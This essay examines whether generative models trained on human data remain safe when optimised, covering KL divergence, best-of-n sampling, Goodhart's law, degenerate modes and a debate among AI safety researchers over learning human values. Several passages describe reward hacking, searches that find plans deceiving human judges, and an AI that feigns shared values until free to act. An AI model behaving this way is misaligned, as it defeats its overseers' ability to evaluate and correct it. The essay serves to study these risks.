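# Whether generative models trained on human data stay safe when they are optimised

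## What does a generative model learn, and what changes when it is optimised?

A generative model is a computer model that learns from examples, such as photographs, molecules or text, to produce new items of the same kind. Some generative models assign a probability to every possible output, and some only draw samples. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, does both. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text.

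Developers usually want more from a generative model than outputs that resemble its training data. They want a better picture, a molecule with a useful property or an answer that users approve of, so they search the model's outputs for high-scoring ones or train the model further to produce them. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety disagree about whether these optimised outputs stay as realistic and harmless as the original data.

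### Learning a distribution

Statisticians treat the examples as draws from an unknown data distribution, written p, which gives each possible photograph or text x a probability p(x). The model defines a distribution of its own, q. Training by maximum likelihood adjusts the model's parameters to make the total log-probability of the training examples as high as possible. With plenty of examples this amounts to raising the average of log q(x) over draws from p, and that average splits into two parts:

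average over p of log q(x) = −H(p) − KL(p||q)

Here H(p) is the entropy of the data, and KL(p||q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over samples x from p. The divergence is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Since H(p) does not depend on the model, raising the likelihood is equivalent to lowering KL(p||q).

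The divergence averages the log ratio over real data. If q gives almost no probability to a kind of text that people write, the log ratio for those texts is very large and the divergence rises. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this with a bound. For x drawn from the data and any N of at least e, the chance that the model gives x no more than 1/N of its true probability is at most KL(p||q)/log(N/e). If the divergence is one nat, the model gives a thousandth or less of the true probability to at most 17% of real data. The bound can be far too high. In the paper's graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew with the length of the sequence while this measure of coverage did not.

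The trained model q gives probability to real data, and its errors are small on average over the data distribution p. There is no similar guarantee for the model's own outputs. Suppose q samples from p 99.9% of the time and produces junk the other 0.1%. Then q(x) is at least 0.999·p(x) for every x, so KL(p||q) is at most −log 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. Few developers would notice such a small increase in loss.

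A generative model can have a high likelihood and still produce poor samples. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show this with a mixture that draws from a good image model 1% of the time and outputs white noise the other 99%. Its log-likelihood is at most log 100 ≈ 4.61 nats per image below that of the good model, whereas the gap between two competing models on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, can be thousands of nats. Conversely, a lookup table of training images produces convincing pictures but has a very poor likelihood on new ones. More recently, *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that image models with better log-likelihood often have slightly worse FID, a standard score for sample quality.

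KL(q||p), which swaps the two distributions, averages over what the model produces, and it is infinite if the model ever produces something that the data never contain. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, describes how the two directions differ when the model is too simple for the data. Minimising KL(p||q) gives a model that covers every cluster of the data but also puts some probability where there are no data, while minimising KL(q||p) gives one that concentrates on the largest cluster and drops the smaller ones. Huszár holds that the second direction is closer to what people judge when they look at samples, but it is impractical as a training objective, because computing it requires p itself and developers only have samples from p.

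Some errors are arguably unavoidable for language models. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) starts from the trivial case of a model that gives every string positive probability, and so will sometimes output a false one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on the error rate of a base model, meaning the generative model before anyone optimises it for an objective, assuming that its training text contains no errors. The model can be used to classify statements by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model then generates errors at a rate at least about twice this classifier's error rate, less some correction terms that are usually small. No classifier does well on facts without a pattern, such as strangers' birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the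 training data, Kalai and colleagues expect the base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

A model that fits its data imperfectly can still produce realistic outputs. Chandramoorthy and de Clercq (2025), in *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?*, consider data that lie on a manifold, here a thin surface within the space of all possible outputs, as realistic images are thought to do. If the directions in which the generator is most sensitive run parallel to that surface, its errors move samples along the surface instead of off it. Each sample then stays plausible, but the model gets the proportions of different outputs wrong. They leave open how to ensure that a model meets this condition. We therefore can't tell from a small divergence alone whether all of a model's outputs are realistic or some are occasionally junk.

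### Sampling, conditioning and maximising

Which of the two we have matters more for some uses than for others. The simplest use is sampling, which returns each output x with probability q(x), so a fault with probability 0.1% appears about once in a thousand samples.

Conditioning restricts the model to outputs with some property. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the new distribution as q(x)·b(x)/Z, where q(x) is the base model's probability of output x, b(x) is 1 if x has the property and 0 if it does not, and Z is the base model's total probability of the property. The simplest way to sample from this distribution is filtering, which means generating outputs until one has the property. The outputs that pass keep their relative proportions, so a fault can become at most 1/Z times as common. If a chatbot swears in a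 tenth of its replies, filtering out the swearing raises the rate of any other fault by about 11% at most. If only one in a million outputs has the property, the limit is a factor of a million, which is too loose to be reassuring.

Conditioning can also produce good output from a model whose samples are usually bad. When the mixture of 99% noise is given half of a real photograph to complete, the good component assigns the visible half a much higher probability than the noise does, so nearly all the weight shifts to the good component. Theis and colleagues show that the completion is almost as good as it would be without the noise. Conditioning on a property found mostly in the noise would shift the weight towards the noise instead.

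Maximising means searching for the output, or the policy, with the highest score r(x). A policy is a rule, such as a language model, that gives the probability of each action or output in each situation. Korbak and colleagues point out that if reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) maximises only the expected score, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, or on several if they tie, even when the score is perfect. The learned distribution q affects where the search begins but not which policy is best. In practice, researchers have seen text become less fluent and less varied in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Developers therefore usually subtract from the score a KL penalty, which grows as the policy departs from the base model. Maximising q(x) itself, instead of an outside score, leads to the mode, the model's most probable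 output.

### Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

A system's true objective is what its designers want from it. A computer can seldom calculate this, so designers optimise a proxy reward, a score that approximates it. For language models, the proxy is often a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements to predict which of two answers people prefer.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general difficulty in 1975, writing about monetary policy: a pattern that economists find in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People use the name Goodhart's law for both, and for several distinct failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four:

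- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high proxy value also chooses lucky noise.
- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads low in winds beyond its design limit.
- Causal: the act of intervening breaks the link. A teacher who alters the grades has not taught anyone anything.
- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own exploit the measure, as in the (possibly legendary) story of Indians who bred cobras to collect a colonial bounty on dead ones.

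Searching through a generative model's outputs mainly leads to the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law. How much harm they do depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the proxy as the goal plus an independent error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates fades very slowly as selection tightens, and harder selection does no damage. If the error is heavy-tailed (its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially) and its tail is thicker than the goal's, that correlation can turn negative, and further selection makes the results worse.

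El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for such cases. When the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can already be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, and by the same rule the top 0.1% would require about 0.9999995. No reward model trained on human judgements is likely to reach that level, because the people who supply the judgements often disagree.

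Optimisation pressure is the extent to which selection or training for a score moves outputs away from the base model. The usual measure is KL(π||q), where π is the optimised policy and q is the base model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used this measure in its experiments, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses it as a constraint, maximising expected proxy reward over policies within K nats of the base model. KL(π||q) is an average over the optimised policy's outputs, so it is infinite if that policy can produce an output that the base model never does. But if the base model produces an output once in a thousand samples, a policy that gives that output every time is only log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats away.

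The simplest way to apply such pressure is best-of-n: draw n samples from the base model and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Its divergence from the base model satisfies

KL ≤ log n − (n−1)/n

which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The formula comes from ranks. Let u be the share of base-model samples that score below a given output. For a single sample u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while for the best of n it has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence between the two is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over the best-of-n ranks, that is, log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u, and this last average equals −1/n.

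Many papers had treated the formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of them preferred. The divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that n draws rarely contain the same one twice, as is usual for long texts.

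### A flaw in one sample out of a thousand

Suppose that 99.9% of a model's samples are sound. The other 0.1% have some flaw, such as a confident false claim or code that deletes files, and the proxy reward happens to rank these flawed samples above all the others. A single sample is flawed with probability 0.001. Best-of-1,000 uses the same base model, but it returns a sound output only if all 1,000 samples are sound, so it returns a flawed one with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

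The next table sets the result beside two other relations between flaw and score.

| Samples drawn (n) | Bound on KL, in nats | Flawed, if flaws score highest | Flawed, if score is unrelated to flaws | Flawed, if flaws score lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
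| 10,000 | 8.2 | 99.995% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

In the last column, best-of-n returns a flawed output only when all n samples are flawed. With ten samples, the probability of that is 10^−30. Selecting on a score that penalises flaws is a powerful safeguard, and it gets stronger as n increases. The same arithmetic explains why developers like the method. If a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts and correct solutions score highest, best-of-1,000 finds one 63% of the time.

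The example assumes independent samples, a flaw rate of 0.1% on this particular request, and a proxy that errs on every flawed output, always in the same direction. The last assumption is the strongest. If only a tenth of the flawed outputs score highest and the rest score badly, the figure for n = 1,000 falls from 63% to about 9.5%. Whatever the scores, best-of-n cannot raise the probability of a flaw above n times its base rate, so a one-in-a-billion flaw stays rare at any n that developers are likely to use.

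The assumption is still plausible, because the usual way to build a reward model leaves room for this kind of error. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the quality of a reward model by its average squared error on samples from the base model. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and one sample in a thousand is flawed. If the reward model scores every sound output correctly but gives each flawed one a 1 instead of a 0, its average squared error is 0.001. That is excellent by this measure, just as losing only 0.001 nats to junk is excellent for a generative model. Both averages give little weight to rare outputs, even though best-of-n selects for them.

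Huang and colleagues also saw this effect in practice on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used a publicly available reward model to choose among n answers from a language model. As n grew, accuracy first rose above the base model's and later declined, while the proxy reward stayed high. Researchers use the term overoptimisation for this later stage, when more optimisation of the proxy reward lowers the true objective. Reward hacking is a related term for any output or behaviour that scores highly on the proxy by means that fail the true objective.

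### Imitation as a source of safe behaviour

In AI safety, the flaw we care about is a harmful act, and the data are human behaviour. One proposal for building safe systems is to train an imitator, a model that predicts what trusted people would do next. The trusted policy is the behaviour of these people, who are assumed to avoid the outcomes we fear. People seldom write computer viruses or try to disable their supervisors, so a good imitator should seldom do so either. This argument has some force when we simply sample from the imitator, but a good fit to the trusted people's behaviour does not by itself limit what else the imitator produces, as the mixture with 0.1% junk showed.

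Developers train imitative models further before deploying them. Chen and colleagues describe two standard stages for language models, in which the model learns to predict text and is then trained for particular tasks, typically by reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues note that best-of-n is widely used throughout the second stage. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to use predictive models safely, treats part of this second stage as conditioning, and adds that developers usually want to impose conditions where they would not want to maximise the reward without bound. On that view, the distribution learned in the first stage, called the prior, continues to shape behaviour after training for reward. On the opposing view, enough optimisation will produce whatever behaviour the proxy reward overrates, however rare it was among the people who supplied the data.

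## Does the ease of learning faces show that human values can be learned safely?

Part of this disagreement goes back to *Value is Fragile*, a January 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety. Yudkowsky argues that a future whose rulers do not inherit human morals in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". He claims that human value has several components and that losing any one of certain components would ruin everything, though he does not think every error would be fatal.

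His best-known example is boredom. Suppose an AI shares all our values except the wish for variety. It would use some resources to find the best possible moment and the rest to replay it forever. Another example is the value of contact with reality, without which people might spend their lives in pleasant simulations. In *In Praise of Boredom*, also from 2009, Yudkowsky lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities without any one of which the future would lose most of its expected value, though he admits that making such a list is "a fool's errand".

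Thirteen years later, Katja Grace (2022) started the dispute about faces with her reply in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Grace accepts that removing a component of human value could be disastrous, but thinks we can infer little from this about the smaller errors she expects from a system trained on many examples. Human faces are also "fragile" in Yudkowsky's sense, since a face without a nose looks wrong at once, yet image generators don't leave out noses. Grace showed eight faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that displays computer-generated portraits, without picking out the best ones. She reported that almost none of the site's faces are obviously misshapen, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory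 might leave out the nose. Grace guesses that writing values down was closer to the plan in 2009.

Grace's comparison with faces is part of a wider argument against treating existential risk from AI as close to certain, though she still considers it a reasonable concern. People's values differ, and even one person could arrive at different values by reflecting in different ways, so Grace treats human values as a region and not a single point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, she argues, the result should be no worse on average than a future run by some other human. She expects the distance between an AI's values and the ones its trainers intended to shrink with more data. That distance could be large if there are too few examples, or if training accidentally produces a system with goals of its own, which pretends to share ours until it is free to act.

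### How much harm can a small error do?

Ege Erdil, who discussed the post at length with Ronny Fernandez, disliked the idea of a single distance d. Any two value systems that differ materially, he said, will disagree strongly about some possible world. Fernandez proposed a way to define the distance anyway. Let U be our utility function, a rule that gives each possible world a number for how good it is, and let V be the AI's. Find the world that each function rates highest, then compare these two worlds by our own standard:

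d = U(best world according to U) − U(best world according to V)

Both expected d to be large on this definition, even between two people. If they are right, Grace's comparison with a future run by another human is less comforting than it sounds. A large d could equally mean that the definition is too severe, because it gives each set of values unlimited power over the world, which no person has ever had.

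A small example shows how Yudkowsky and Grace could both be right. Suppose we divide a fixed budget between joy, friendship and variety, and that U is the sum of w·log x over the three goods, where x is a good's share of the budget and w is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and the best division gives each good a share equal to its weight. An agent with slightly different weights v divides the budget according to v instead, and the loss is

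d = sum of w·log(w/v) = KL(w||v)

which is the divergence that also measures the error of a generative model. If the true weights are 50%, 30% and 20% and the agent's are 45%, 33% and 22%, the loss is 0.005, as bad as wasting half a percent of the budget. If the agent's weight for variety drops to 0.1% and the other two grow in proportion, the loss is about 0.88, as bad as wasting 59% of the budget. At a weight of zero the loss is infinite. Small errors in the weights do little damage here, and a missing component is a catastrophe.

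The example leaves out errors about what the goods are. If the agent's concept of joy also covers something that isn't joy but is easier to produce, the agent will produce that instead, however accurate its weights. A general condition for safety covers this case too. Suppose V differs from U by at most ε in every world the agent could bring about. Then V overrates the agent's favourite world by at most ε and underrates ours by at most ε, so d is at most 2ε. This condition has to hold in every reachable world, but training only reduces the average error over the examples, which can stay low despite a huge error in some other world. I think this difference underlies much of the argument about faces, though the participants rarely put it in these terms.

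### What would the most face-like image look like?

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Grace on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that an AI can certainly work out what a face is, but the most face-like thing it could produce would not look much like a human face. Readers then disagreed about which image he meant.

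One commenter took it to be the image at the centre of the generator's latent space. The website that Grace used ran on StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator network turns a list of random numbers, called the latent, into an image, and a discriminator network learns to tell these images from photographs. The random numbers follow a bell curve around zero, so the most probable latent is all zeros. The commenter fed this latent to StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version, and posted the result, which was a normal face.

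The most probable latent need not produce the most probable image, as another commenter pointed out. Many latents may lead to the same image, in which case their probabilities add up. Even if the generator g is invertible, so that each image x comes from exactly one latent z, the density of the image is

p(x) = p(z) / |det g′(z)|

where the determinant measures how much the generator stretches the space around z. If it stretches the centre a great deal, the face found there can have a lower density than some image further out. Text gives a warning about such maxima: one participant remarked that the most probable essay is a single word or, after a correction for length, the same word over and over.

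Erdil was instead describing the image that gets the highest score from a fixed discriminator. He expected it to look unrealistic, and said that researchers avoid making faces this way because they know it fails. The mathematics of GANs makes his expectation plausible. If real images have density p(x) and generated ones q(x), and the discriminator is trained on equal numbers of each, its best estimate of the probability that x is real is p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). For an image that practically never occurs in either group, both densities are close to zero and training hardly constrains the score. Nearly all possible arrangements of pixels are like this, so a search over all of them has many chances to find a meaningless image with a high score.

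The image with the highest score is the relevant comparison for an agent that optimises, because such an agent looks for the plan that its evaluation rates best, whether or not that plan is typical. One commenter compared this to writing a really good essay, where the writer wants the essay that scores highest for quality rather than the most typical one. The normal face from StyleGAN2-ADA is therefore good evidence that the generator has learned faces, but it is no evidence about whether an image found by searching hard for the highest face score would still look like a face.

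Grace's point was that learned models of complicated things do not leave out important parts. Soares's answer does not refute this, because a model can include those parts even if its discriminator is easy to fool. People may be easy to fool in the same way. One commenter expected that an image built to excite a person's face-detecting brain cells as much as possible would look monstrous too, yet human brains work well enough.

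### Does an agent have to maximise a score?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, based his reply on this similarity with people. He argued that someone who wants a good relationship does not search for the partner who would most strongly activate their concept of an awesome relationship, because they care about the relationship itself and have no wish to maximise the concept's activation. Turner accepted that if a person considered such an extreme plan, the concept would strongly incline them towards it, but he expected that they would neither come across the plan nor want to look for it.

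Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) applies the idea to AI. Many proposals for safe AI require a grading procedure that stays accurate for every plan an agent might submit, and Turner calls such robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". An agent that cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person thinks its plan will produce has reason to look for plans that the person overrates, whereas an agent that wants diamonds gains nothing by fooling its own judgement. The second agent's values can even fail in some situations, provided that it knows about them. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters one holiday home. If he knows this about himself, he will stay away.

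The example works because the man knows his weakness in advance, and an AI may not know its own. Critics also pointed out that a useful AI's plans have to be strongly selected however it works internally, so someone needs to explain why that selection favours good outcomes. An agent with slightly inhuman values might never try to deceive a grader and still compete with people for resources. Developers can also reintroduce the search for the grader's errors themselves, because best-of-n sampling picks outputs that a reward model overrates even if the model producing them is not optimising for the reward.

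Jacob Cannell, a frequent commenter on the forum LessWrong, defended Grace's analogy on other grounds. By 2022 the best image generators were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. A second network, a classifier, can steer the steps towards an image that fits a description y. The aim is to sample from

p(x|y) ∝ p(x)·p(y|x)

where p(x) is the generator's learned prior and p(y|x) is the classifier's probability that image x fits the description. Cannell's point was that extra computing power, in training or in sampling, makes these images more realistic and never pushes them towards maximum "faciness". He expected the same of diffusion planners, which generate trajectories (sequences of actions and their predicted results) in place of images. If such a planner went wrong, in his view, the equivalent would be a realistic picture of a corpse when the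 user had asked for a happy person. This happens when the classifier is too weak for the generator, and he proposed to keep improving the two together and to test the whole system in a simulated world first.

Cannell is right about sampling, but developers can also increase the classifier's influence by raising its term to a power s, which gives roughly p(x)·p(y|x)^s. The prior gives a lot of protection at moderate values of s and eventually none. Suppose that a flawed image is a million times less probable under the prior than a sound one, and that the classifier gives the flawed image 0.99 and the sound one 0.9. The flawed image is about a million times rarer at s = 1 and about 390,000 times rarer at s = 10, but the two are about equally common at s = 145, and the flawed image is about 190 times more common at s = 200. Cannell himself noted that increasing the classifier's influence in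 diffusion planners produces trajectories that score higher but look less and less realistic.

Staying close to the prior also limits what a planner can do. One of Cannell's opponents predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would be very hard to steer into producing good faces. The opponent thought that most good futures would look strange by present standards, so a planner tied to familiar plans could not reach them. Cannell answered that a planner can retrain on its own simulated experience and learn new kinds of plan, as people do. That would probably work, but each round of retraining moves the prior further from human behaviour, and the reason for trusting the prior was that it was learned from human data.

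### Rare errors and errors that nobody notices

Erdil's main objection concerned the harm that mistakes can do. If a face generator produces a monstrosity once in a quadrillion images, nobody is harmed, and the developers can use the failure to correct the model. An AI that controls something important might leave nobody able to correct it. Erdil borrowed a distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes learning from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Good average performance is enough when each mistake does little harm, but it doesn't limit the damage from a single catastrophic act.

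The objection depends heavily on the failure rate. A system that made a billion important decisions a day, with one chance in a quadrillion of disaster each time, would run for about 2,700 years on average before its first disaster. Few technologies are that safe. However, Erdil guessed that one or two in a million faces on Grace's website would look very unrealistic, and at one in a million the same system would fail a thousand times a day. Eight good faces are too few to distinguish between these rates, or even to rule out a failure rate of 10%, at which all eight would come out well 43% of the time.

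Error rates also hold only for the conditions in which they were measured. Erdil expected a capable AI to meet situations unlike its training data, and to choose its actions by a search that favours unusual ones. A one-in-a-quadrillion failure rate is reassuring if the system samples as it did in testing, but much less so if new circumstances make the failure common.

Fernandez considered Grace's sections on values the best part of her post, but he raised what may be a more serious difficulty. People judge faces almost perfectly, so it is very hard to make an image that looks like a human face to everybody but isn't one. But a plan can look excellent to every human judge and turn out to be awful. Fernandez gave the example of checking that a diamond is still in its room, when a thief could arrange for everything to look right. He concluded that the complexity of human values alone is no reason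 to expect machine learning to fail at them, so long as we can evaluate the results well, and Erdil agreed.

More data will not remove the judges' systematic mistakes. A model trained on human ratings learns what people approve of, including where they are wrong, so its error on the true objective does not shrink even as its error on the ratings goes to zero. Grace's expectation that d shrinks with more data therefore holds only for chance errors. One commenter added that difficult tasks make this worse, because a search for high ratings will tend to find a way to deceive the judges first unless deceiving them is at least as hard as doing the task properly.

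Cannell was somewhat reassured by the history of image models. Computers could recognise objects better than people years before they could generate convincing pictures, so judging plans may also prove easier than making them. This seems reasonable for ordinary plans. But the image classifiers of that period got their high scores on ordinary photographs, which does not show that they would correctly classify images designed to deceive them.

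### Knowing human values and caring about them

Some of Grace's critics thought she had answered a claim nobody made. They said the worry was always that a superintelligent AI would understand human values perfectly well but not care about them. Cannell disagreed. He said that around 2009 it was far from obvious that an AI could learn an accurate model of human values before it became dangerous, and that Yudkowsky doubted neural networks would do so. If Cannell is right, the success of image generators is evidence against one of the original reasons for concern, but it has little bearing on whether an AI will act on the values it has learned to describe.

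Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise this second problem in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training an AI to behave in a certain way does not reliably give it the goals its trainers intended. They compare this to natural selection, which shaped people to seek sugar and have children, but produced people who invented sucralose and contraception. Sucralose is also a difficult case for Turner, because people deliberately looked for something that tastes sweet without supplying the energy that sugar does.

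A common objection to the comparison is that selective breeding resembles AI development more closely than natural selection does. Breeders choose animals for the traits they want, and they have produced reliably docile dogs. One reader looked for a reply in the book's online supplement and reported finding none. But dogs are less capable than their breeders, who can generally see whether a dog is behaving well. The objection is therefore stronger for AI systems whose conduct people can judge, as they can with faces, than for systems whose plans they cannot follow.

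### What experiments could settle

Researchers can test several of these claims without building a dangerous agent. They can increase how strongly a score steers an image generator or a language model and record when the outputs stop being good by an independent standard. If quality holds up far beyond the settings that developers use, that would support Cannell's confidence in learned priors, while an early collapse would support Soares's position. They can also compare a reward model's errors on ordinary samples with its errors on the samples it ranks highest, which would show how poorly the average error predicts the error on top-ranked samples.

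Researchers could test evaluability with tasks whose true outcome is discovered later, such as writing computer programs that may have hidden faults. They could ask people to rate the programs first, then check whether training on those ratings produces programs that work better or only look better. Turner's claim is harder to test because it concerns an agent's goals as well as its score. One approach would be to give a trained agent an easy way to raise its score without doing the task, and check whether it does so when it clearly understands that raising the score is different from doing the task.

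## Are a model's most probable outputs its most human-like ones?

The most probable output of a text or image model, its mode, is often something no person would produce, even though the model learned from what people write or photograph. If the mode were the most human-like output, searching for it would be a way to optimise without a proxy reward to exploit. Simple probability is part of the reason it often isn't.

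### A biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and we flip it 100 times. The most likely single sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the more likely result of every flip. Its probability is 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10^−23. A particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has probability 0.6^60 × 0.4^40, or about 5.9 × 10^−30, which is 11 million times smaller. Yet 100 heads is so rare that a computer simulating a billion runs of 100 flips every second would take about 485,000 years, on average, to produce it once.

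We see about 60 heads because about 1.4 × 10^28 sequences have exactly 60, and together they account for 8% of runs. Sequences with 50 to 70 heads account for about 97%. Information theorists use the term typical set for the sequences whose log-probability is close to the average, which here is −67.3 nats. Samples nearly always fall into this set. The mode, 100 heads, lies outside it because its log-probability of −51.1 nats is too high.

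With more flips the mode becomes even less typical. The gap between its log-probability and the average grows in proportion to the number of flips, while the standard deviation across runs grows only with the square root. At 100 flips the gap is 16 nats and the standard deviation is 2. At 10,000 flips they are about 1,620 and 20.

The log-probability of a text or an image is also a sum over many parts, so we should expect the most probable one to be atypical too. But tokens and pixels depend on one another, unlike coin flips, and the comparison is only partly right for images. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to estimate the log-probability of small photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The values covered a broad range instead of gathering around an average as they do for the coin. Sparse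 images were the most probable and dense textures the least.

### Degenerate modes in text

Translation systems have usually used beam search, which builds a translation token by token and keeps only the few most probable partial translations at each step, so it can miss the most probable complete translation (the mode). Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search that always finds the mode. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, so their program could drop any partial translation that had become less probable than the best complete one found so far.

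They ran this search with an English–German model on 2,169 news sentences. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. The exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with a human translation, while beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3. Beam search failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and it worked largely because of these failures.

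Stahlberg and Byrne regarded this as a serious failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attributed the problem more to searching for the mode, the single most probable translation. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length and choice of words, whereas beam search usually produced shorter translations. Depending on the language and the kind of text, between 3% and 33% of sentences had any empty translations among their 1,000 samples, with about one each. For more than 40% of German and English news sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. Eikema and Aziz concluded that when a model spreads its probability over so many translations, its mode is "essentially arbitrary".

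Typical samples are not necessarily good translations, however. On METEOR, another measure of agreement with human translators, single samples averaged 22.4 on the test sets, compared with 28.6 for beam search. Eikema and Aziz scored 28.8 with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which here meant drawing 30 samples and choosing the one that agreed most, on average, with the others. This method almost never picks an empty translation, because an empty translation resembles none of the other samples.

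In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) extended the exact search to language models with 7 billion parameters, but they lacked the resources to search the largest public models. The next table combines their results with the earlier ones.

| Model | Task | Empty modes | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base size | English–German translation | 51.8% | Stahlberg and Byrne |
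| Transformer, large size | English–German translation | 25.8% | Stahlberg and Byrne |
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% | Yoshida and colleagues |
| GPT-2, further trained on stories | Completing stories | 28.7% | Yoshida and colleagues |
| LLaMA-7B | Answering instructions | 70.7% | Yoshida and colleagues |
| Alpaca (LLaMA trained on instructions) | Answering instructions | 16% | Yoshida and colleagues |
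| Guanaco (LLaMA trained as a chatbot) | Answering instructions | 7.7% | Yoshida and colleagues |

Some of the other modes were bad too. LLaMA's modes often repeated the prompt, Guanaco's were often a fragment of it, and Alpaca's was a placeholder for a missing answer on 46 of 1,000 prompts. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer.

Yoshida and colleagues then looked for the most probable output of a given length. When that length was long enough for a full sentence, the most probable translations and stories were nearly always fluent. For one Chinese sentence about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", with a probability of about 1 in 15,000. The model gave an empty translation a higher probability, about 1 in 2,700, so the empty translation is the mode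 even though a user who sampled translations would rarely see it.

When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were only slightly longer than that minimum. When they instead fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU on the sentences they tried, against 37.0 for beam search.

Conditioning on length does not fix a mode that repeats the prompt, and Yoshida and colleagues could run the search only up to 12 tokens. For LLaMA, they used an approximate search guided by a classifier they had trained on a reward model's judgements. Human raters preferred its answers to those of ordinary beam search 55% of the time and preferred beam search's answers 30.5% of the time. But the approximate search does not rely on the model's probabilities alone.

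### Is the model at fault?

Even a perfect model can have a bad mode (its most probable output), as Yoshida and colleagues show with an example. Suppose there are 2^100 equally likely good abstracts for a scientific paper, but a share ε of the training examples contain one of ten equally common pieces of junk instead. Each piece of junk then has probability ε/10, and each good abstract has probability (1 − ε)/2^100. A perfect model reproduces these probabilities, so its mode is junk if ε exceeds about 7.9 × 10^−30. One faulty example in a trillion is far more than enough. If there were only 20 good abstracts, ε would have to exceed one third.

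The example fits the finding that LLaMA's modes were sensible mainly for factual questions. It also fits the finding that a translation model's mode was empty more often for longer sentences, even though the model gave the empty translation a lower probability for them. The number of acceptable translations grows very quickly with length, so the probability of the best one fell even faster than that of the empty one.

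A different kind of noise makes the mode better than the data. Suppose each word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of being misspelled. Samples contain ten misspellings on average, and only about one in 38,000 (0.9^100) contains none. The mode has no misspellings, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. This makes it better than what people usually write, and therefore untypical.

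*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that we should judge a model by its whole distribution. But it also examines why the mode, the model's most probable output, can be bad, and looks for ways to use it anyway. If bad modes come from junk in the training data, better training will reproduce the junk more faithfully, so developers have to clean the data or require the output to meet a condition.

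There is also evidence of real faults in models. The larger of Stahlberg and Byrne's two Transformers gave an empty translation the highest probability half as often as the smaller one, which would be odd if empty translations were simply a feature of the texts. The two models may also have differed in their training, so this comparison is only suggestive.

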